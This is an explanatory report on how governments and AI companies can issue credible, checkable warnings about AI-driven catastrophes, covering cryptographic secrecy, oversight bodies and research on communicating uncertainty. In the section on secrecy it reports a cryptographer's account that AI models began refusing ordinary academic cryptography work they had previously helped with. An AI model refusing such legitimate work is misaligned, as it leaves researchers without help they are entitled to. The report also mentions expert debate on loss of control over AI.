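### When secrecy is justified

A company can often fix a software flaw with an update and then explain it. A flaw in the mathematics of encryption is harder to fix, because millions of devices may rely on that encryption and some of them cannot be updated. The US government's deadline for switching to new encryption is 2030. If the companies published their method now, they would help attackers for years before most defenders could respond. The NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read once they can, so publication could also expose secrets sent long ago.

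Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to defend. A hospital that does not know which of its systems are at risk cannot decide which to replace first. Naming the algorithms would tell attackers where to look, and they too have AI models that could help them search. But Valsorda made a detailed guess within a day, and foreign intelligence services can presumably guess as well as he can. If he was right, the secrecy hurt defenders more than attackers. If he was wrong, some defenders may have started with the wrong systems.

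The joint statement does not include digital fingerprints of the findings, which would have made the companies' claims easier to check later without revealing anything now. A digital fingerprint is a short code that anyone can calculate from a document but that gives no clue to its contents. Once the world had moved to the new standards, the companies could have released the documents, and anyone could have confirmed that they matched the codes. This would have established what the companies had found and when, although it would not have proved in December that the findings were correct.

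Secrecy can also reduce the number of people able to check AI warnings. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attacks, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. In the same statement, they announced stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, the academic cryptographer Grubbs (2026) accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but reports that models have begun refusing ordinary academic work that they would have helped with weeks earlier. Grubbs fears that the NSA could gain the control over independent research that it has sought at various times for half a century.

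The NSA spies on foreign communications, so it gives something up when it urges people to adopt stronger encryption, which makes that advice more believable. But it may benefit from limits on outside research, so people have more reason to question its support for them. In 2013, leaked documents suggested that the agency had put a secret weakness in a standard for generating random numbers, and US standards officials later withdrew the method. Some people will remember this when the agency tells them which cryptography to use.

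### What the British confirmation added

On Thursday 3 December, two days before the companies' statement, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that the discovery was "new" and "valid". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) also reports that he clearly distinguished it from Monday's paper, which the NSA had not done. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and said ordinary people should not worry about their bank accounts. His agency kept its existing timetable, which calls on organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, but he stressed that the deadlines were not optional.

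The British agency had no shares to sell, and it did not use the discovery to argue for emergency measures. However, Whitehouse said his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and that questions about who made the discovery should go to the NSA. He did not explain how his agency had confirmed that the discovery was valid.

In the worked example, the number of official warnings matters less than how many of the sources examined the evidence separately. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that a company would warn whether or not the danger was real should raise their belief in the danger only from 10 to 15 per cent after its warning. If an honest agency then examines the evidence for itself and agrees, their belief should rise to 59 per cent. But if they think there is an even chance that the agency is just repeating what the company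 told it, their belief should rise only to 23 per cent.

The companies' decision to move their own systems by mid-2027 is another reason to believe them, since the move costs money and distracts engineers. They would have had to move eventually, though, so the warning adds only the expense of moving sooner. Mathematicians can also settle a claim about encryption once they see the work, which they cannot do with a prediction about human extinction.

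### Who could check

The US government test centre that Americans might expect to check AI companies' claims has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. The centre is part of the Commerce Department and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, describes a small organisation in difficulty. The department hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute is now also its acting director. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

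Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information on a plan to move three of the agency's senior officials there. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions, but pointed to its new task force and to a report on AI risks that Trump has commissioned from his science council, which Sacks co-chairs.

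Neither side has shown that anyone changed a finding. But a test centre can reassure the public only if people think it would also publish bad news, and that is harder to believe when the centre reports to a White House that has called AI dangers a hoax. A warning from the centre would be more credible, however, because it would contradict the people the centre reports to. At present the centre publishes neither reassurances nor warnings.

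| Possible checker | What it can examine | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Models that developers agree to submit | It has stopped publishing and may answer to the White House |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Models that developers share with it | It depends on the companies' cooperation, and its government has its own diplomatic aims |
| Evaluators that companies invite | Whatever the company lets them see | The company can limit or end their access |
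| University researchers | Published work and public models | Companies can restrict how they use the models |
| A national office for incident reports | Incidents that companies have to report | It would depend on rules that Washington has not yet settled |

Each of these could do part of the checking. University cryptographers could test a published attack but not the claim that an unreleased model had found one. An invited evaluator such as METR could see unreleased models, but it could not force a company to disclose an incident like the Medicare breach.

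An office that tracks AI incidents could help the public check warnings about AI. Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* proposed one in 2025, modelled on the systems that track cybersecurity breaches, along with stronger technical expertise in government. It argued that companies also have reason to want this, since one statistical analysis associated the Three Mile Island accident with a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide. The office would also make it easier to compare companies, because outsiders could see how long each took to report. It would need the power to penalise late reports, because otherwise companies that reported promptly would look worse than those that kept quiet.

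Car safety offers a fuller model. The US road safety agency crashes cars itself, publishes the results and sets the standards that manufacturers must meet, so a buyer does not have to trust the manufacturer or the president. AI developers decide for themselves whether to submit a model to CAISSI. The companies that signed the White House accord in September accepted the idea of outside evaluators, but the administration has not said how it will check whether they keep their promises.

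## How to warn openly about an uncertain catastrophe

Officials who issue a warning that outsiders cannot check must decide how much doubt to admit, and many fear that admitting any will reduce trust in them. Experiments since 2020 suggest that the loss is usually small and depends on how they word the doubt.

### Ranges and vague hedges

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read an official figure about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. One group saw only the figure, for example 1,484,000 unemployed people in the United Kingdom. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale,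 average trust in the figure was 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence.

Across their four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and trust in the source by only 0.03. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in the source by 0.21. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect and 0.5 as a medium one. In another of their experiments, on the live BBC News website, 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Readers who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" beside the rate of 3.9 per cent thought the figure less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

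Readers can see from a range how wrong a figure could be, whereas a vague hedge leaves them to guess. But they seem to pay more attention to whether there is a range than to how wide it is. In the second experiment, doubling the width of the range did not make the figure seem more uncertain. A speaker who gives a very wide range should therefore say that it is wide and explain why.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, made the same comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17 per cent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 per cent slightly lowered trust in the number but not in the source, whereas a vague statement of uncertainty lowered both. The researchers then showed British adults either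 current deaths or a forecast of 591 deaths a day for the coming week, in some cases with a range of 371 to 1,081. Ranges did not reduce trust in the numbers or in the people who produced them. Neither study found that admitting uncertainty raised trust, so the argument for ranges is that they do little damage to it.

Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Twenty-three of the studies showed no clear effect. Most of the 28 used invented situations and speakers. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, knew of no research on what happens when a speaker admits uncertainty repeatedly over time. Experiments about unemployment or hospital admissions are also weaker evidence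 about a disaster that has never happened, because statisticians count those things regularly.

Admitting uncertainty at the start may help an authority keep trust later, when the evidence changes. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read a fictional health authority's announcement that a vaccine had no link to heart inflammation. When the finding changed, the authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty in the first place. Batteux and colleagues found much the same for vaccine effectiveness.

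Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, tested statements about COVID-19 vaccines on 600 Americans and statements about extreme weather on 1,001 people. Admitting uncertainty made people trust a statement more if it contradicted their beliefs and less if it agreed with them. A warning about AI that admits uncertainty might therefore gain trust among sceptics but lose it among some people who are already worried.

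### No past cases and divided experts

No AI catastrophe has happened, so any probability given for one is a judgement, and experts' judgements differ widely. Reporting disagreement lowers trust more than reporting a range does. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covered 48 experiments and found none in which expert disagreement helped. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) estimated that admitting a gap in knowledge raises credibility by 0.09 standard deviations, while reporting disagreement lowers it by 0.12. In a *Conflictive Uncertainty* experiment about a medicine, people rated sources' credibility at 38 out of 100 when the sources' information conflicted and 49 when it was ambiguous.

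A warning can limit the damage to its credibility by starting with what experts agree on. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that credibility tends to be lower when experts contradict one another than when they all agree that there is uncertainty. If all the experts consulted agree that a system is vulnerable but disagree about whether attackers could exploit it, the warning can state the agreement first and then explain the disagreement. It should not invent agreement to seem more credible.

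*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is an example of careful reporting that can still mislead. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 AI risks over three rounds. Between rounds they saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons, and could revise their own. On average, they estimated a 21.5 per cent chance (95 per cent confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4) that dangerous AI capabilities, such as helping to develop weapons, would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if current practices continued.

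Saeri and colleagues say such figures describe "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that a small change in their definitions could move a risk above or below 10 per cent. When they asked what would happen if governments and companies took practical precautions, the number of risks with an estimated chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent fell from 18 to 5, which suggests that government action is worthwhile.

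However, their definition of catastrophe includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and comparable damage to things like democracy. A reader may picture a million deaths when an expert was thinking of a financial loss. The interval is also easy to misread, because it describes uncertainty about the panel's average rather than how much the experts disagreed. Suppose nine experts out of ten put a risk at 1 per cent and the tenth puts it at 91 per cent. Their average is 10 per cent, the same as if all ten had said 10 per cent. A warning should therefore state how many experts gave low, middle and high figures, and what each group believes that the others do not.

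The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how experts disagree about a loss of control over AI instead of averaging their opinions. Some find it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm would be so severe. This description is fair, but an official deciding how much to spend on precautions would also want to know how many experts hold each view and how likely they think a loss of control is.

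### Giving people something to do

A meta-analysis of 127 papers found that frightening messages were generally effective, and more so when they also told people how to respond. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites that result and tests warnings about using chatbots for health information. The researchers randomly assigned 500 people to see either a standard one-line disclaimer or a series of cards describing specific risks. Some cards were about health, and some explained how chatbots come to make mistakes.

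The cards lowered trust in chatbots by 0.45 standard deviations, and cards about health lowered it further. But they did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. People who knew more about AI felt more confident after reading the warnings than similar people who saw only the disclaimer, while people who disliked analytical thinking felt less confident. The study measured people's confidence, not whether they went on to use chatbots sensibly. Still, the result suggests that knowing what can go wrong does not by itself tell people when to ask a chatbot and when to see a doctor.

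Warnings about AI catastrophe usually leave out this practical part, as Coxon's did, partly because an individual can do so little. Whoever issues a warning can still tell those able to act, such as utilities, hospitals and legislators, what to do and by when, and tell everyone else that they need to do little or nothing.

### Existing standards

Four existing standards cover parts of the problem. *Five rules for evidence communication* appeared in *Nature* in 2020. Its co-author David Spiegelhalter credits O'Neill with the account of trustworthiness behind it, according to *Be clear be trustworthy* in *Plus*. The World Health Organization published outbreak communication guidelines in 2005, and the CDC has a manual called *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication*. US intelligence analysts must follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence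 better known as *ICD 203*.

| Standard | What it demands | Main gap for a catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| *Five rules* | Inform people instead of persuading them, offer balance but not false balance, disclose uncertainty, state the quality of the evidence, and prepare people for misinformation | Says little about what readers should do |
| WHO guidelines | Build trust, announce early, be transparent, learn what the public believes, and plan ahead | Assumes an outbreak that doctors can soon confirm |
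| CDC manual | Be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect | Being first can conflict with being right, and checking an AI claim can take months |
| *ICD 203* | Use fixed terms for probability, explain the causes of uncertainty, and identify what would change the judgement | Written for officials, who can look up what the terms mean |

The World Health Organization also advises health authorities to be open about what they do not know, as *Key topics in pandemic health risk communication* notes. This eases the conflict between being first and being right, because an agency can announce early if it says which parts may change.

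The intelligence directive *ICD 203* ties each term for probability to a numerical range because analysts can mean different odds by the same phrase. "Likely", for instance, means 55 to 80 per cent. In the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*, the analyst Sherman Kent recalled a 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ran from 20 to 80 per cent. However, the directive never defined its levels of confidence in the evidence, and the US National Intelligence University found that agencies struggled as a result.

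Fixed probability terms work badly with the public. Dhami and Mandel argue in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* that attaching a range to a word does not make the word precise. In laboratory experiments for *Words or Numbers?* (2025), people often misunderstood what the sender meant by a probability word. For medium and high probabilities, they also made different decisions after reading a word than after reading a number, even when they had translated the word correctly. The *ICD 203* term for 5 to 20 per cent, "very unlikely", is especially unsuitable for catastrophes, since few people would use it to describe a 10 per cent chance of a plane crashing.

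### Three notices about one danger

Suppose the cybersecurity agency of a country of 60 million people judges that there is a 5 to 15 per cent chance of a serious attack on power or water supplies within a year. By a serious attack, it means one in which attackers using AI cut off more than a million people for at least three days. A minister might prefer this notice:

> A major attack on the country's power or water supply is very unlikely. We know of no group planning one. Our engineers work with the utilities every day, and the public can carry on as normal.

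Every sentence could be true, and "very unlikely" is the term *ICD 203* prescribes. But the notice leaves out that the agency has found a serious weakness and thinks the chance of an attack could be as high as 15 per cent. This is selective disclosure, and an attack would reveal it. An official who wanted more money might prefer a different version:

> AI can now switch off your power and your water. Attackers could strike at any time and leave more than a million people without supplies for days. It is a question of when, not if. Parliament must fund our emergency programme now.

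By the agency's own estimate, there is at least an 85 per cent chance that the year will pass without such an attack. "When, not if" gives no date, so nobody could ever show that it was wrong. Readers learn how to support the agency's budget but not how to prepare. An open notice might read:

> We think there is a 5 to 15 per cent chance that, within the next 12 months, attackers using AI will cut off power or water to more than a million people for at least three days. If they cut off a million people, any one person's chance of being affected would be between about 1 in 1,200 and 1 in 400. These figures are our analysts' judgement, because there are no past attacks of this kind to calculate them from. In tests in January, two AI models found a way into control equipment that 40 of the country's 210 utilities use. We do not know of any group planning an attack. All eleven of our analysts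 agree that the equipment is vulnerable. Nine put the chance of an attack between 5 and 15 per cent, and two put it below 2 per cent because they think the utilities would detect attackers in time. A university laboratory repeated the tests and confirmed the weakness, but did not check our estimate of the chance of an attack. We are not naming the equipment or describing the method, because repairs will take until September. We have told the utilities, and we will publish our test report after the repairs. The report's digital fingerprint is at the end of this notice, so that anyone can check that we have not altered it. We have asked parliament for more money for this work, and this warning may help our case. Utilities should disconnect the equipment from the internet by 31 March. Everyone else should keep three days' drinking water and a torch at home, as for a winter storm, and anyone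 who relies on powered medical equipment should ask their supplier about backup. You do not need to do anything else. We will update this notice on 1 June, or sooner if our estimate changes. Our estimate would fall once utilities repaired the equipment and rise if we saw criminals selling the method.

The figure for one person matters because a national probability can make the risk to a household look much larger than it is. Shapiro and Cohen found this problem with vague terrorism alerts. The individual figure also explains why the advice is so modest. A household that spent thousands of pounds on a generator because of a 1 in 400 chance would probably be overreacting, but a utility with the vulnerable equipment would not be.

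The statement specifies exactly what the laboratory checked. If the agency had written only that independent experts had "confirmed our findings", readers would have assumed that the experts also agreed with the probability. In December 2026 the public had no such detail about how British officials had confirmed the cryptographic weakness.

A phone alert has room for only the first sentence, the advice and a link. At the end of the year, the agency should report whether an attack happened and how many of the 40 utilities repaired their equipment. Without the repair figures, people could not tell a warning that worked from one that was mistaken.

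### Objections to the open notice

Critics may say that people ignore hedged warnings. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) analysed more than two million tweets in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* and found that science posts spread less widely when they contained uncertain wording. The alarming notice would probably reach more people on social media, and an agency that chooses the open one has to accept that. But the agency can also reach people through phone alerts, broadcasters and letters to utilities, which don't depend on sharing. It can also be firm wherever its evidence is firm. The instruction to disconnect the equipment contains no hedge, because all the analysts agree about the weakness.

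A range such as "5 to 15 per cent" is only a judgement, and others will object that it sounds scientific. But "a serious possibility" is guesswork too, and readers would supply their own numbers for it, as Kent's colleagues did. American analysts have worried about this for decades. In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency began an experiment with printing percentages in two of its main publications, according to the CIA's *ICs Struggle to Express*, but *ICD 203* still requires fixed terms. The objection is right when analysts cannot agree even on whether a chance is nearer 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. In that case they should admit it and explain why they are warning anyway.

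An agency can also make its probability estimates more credible by publishing a record of how its forecasts turn out. One warning at 10 per cent proves little either way, and even if an agency correctly gave ten unrelated events a 10 per cent chance each, there would be a 35 per cent chance that none of them happened. Forecasts about smaller events, such as whether attackers will break into any utility that month, would provide more evidence of the agency's accuracy. If it gave 60 unrelated events a 10 per cent chance each and none happened, the public could conclude that it exaggerates, because the chance of that result would be only about 1 in 550 if the forecasts were accurate. A good record on small events would not prove that the agency is right about a catastrophe, but it would be better evidence than an official's assurance.

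Openness can also help opponents. The notice withholds the method from attackers, but it reports that two analysts put the chance below 2 per cent, and an official who wanted to dismiss the danger could quote only them. Dries and colleagues (2025) note that some people exploited uncertainty in this way to cast doubt on climate science and on the link between tobacco and cancer, but they found no sign that admitting uncertainty polarised their readers. Leaving out the dissent would also be risky, because critics who quote the two analysts do more damage if the agency has not already published their reasons. The American white paper on Iraq did not identify the experts who disagreed about the aluminium tubes, and the omission became part of the case against the government.

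Campaigners also object that warnings of extinction do not move people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to get people politically involved, and messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers remote from their own lives. It makes an exception for *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, because many viewers remembered bombed cities.

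The paper came out ten months before Coxon's post reached a huge audience, and the post showed that warnings of extinction can get attention. That attention may not lead to lasting political involvement, and the message test is still relevant evidence. Concrete examples are also often easier to understand and act on, so the worked notice describes power cuts instead of a general danger from AI.

But Trippenbach and colleagues choose their themes to build public pressure for regulation. They acknowledge that a vivid story, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, can make people think such cases are more common than they are, yet they recommend using such stories "regardless of how common they may be". That conflicts with the rule in *Five rules for evidence communication* to inform people, not persuade them. Campaigners who are worried about children can honestly campaign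 about children, but some may be mainly concerned about extinction and talk about children because it polls better. To be honest, they should state both concerns and say which matters more to them, even though admitting this would lose them some supporters.

### What agencies and companies owe the public

The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged AI developers and government bodies most responsible for addressing AI risks, and AI users and the general public most vulnerable to them. Developers usually see the evidence first, so their main duty is to report it quickly and in stages. They should also let outside evaluators publish results without their approval, and give staff written rules on what employees may tell those evaluators. A dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissals would then at least start from rules that everyone could read.

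A company that warns the public should disclose what it stands to gain, including any share sale, fundraising or law it is promoting at the time. It should also make its forecasts checkable. If Amodei had given a probability for the internet takeover he warned of, defined what would count as one and promised to review the forecast after 12 months, readers could have compared it with what happened. A company can speak with some authority about what its own models did in tests, but it is less able to estimate the chance of a national disaster, which also depends on attackers and utilities it does not control.

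The agency should make that estimate because it can compare evidence from several companies and has no model to sell. It should also publish dissenting views, tell people what to do, and review its warnings on dates announced in advance. Because agencies have budgets to defend, an outside body, such as a parliamentary committee with security clearance, should review what the agency withholds.

Ministers can interfere with public warnings, but the way official statistics are published offers a possible safeguard. Britain's Office for National Statistics publishes on dates it announces beforehand, and since 2017 it has generally not shown ministers its figures in advance. A fixed timetable for AI risk estimates would make it harder for a government to delay an awkward one, and people would notice if an estimate were missing. A minister could still call the estimate a hoax, but people could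 compare the agency's published reasons with the minister's.

If a government hides or denies a danger that a company has good evidence for, the company may have to warn the public itself. It should name the outsiders who checked the evidence and say that the government disagrees and why, so that people learn about the dispute from the warning.
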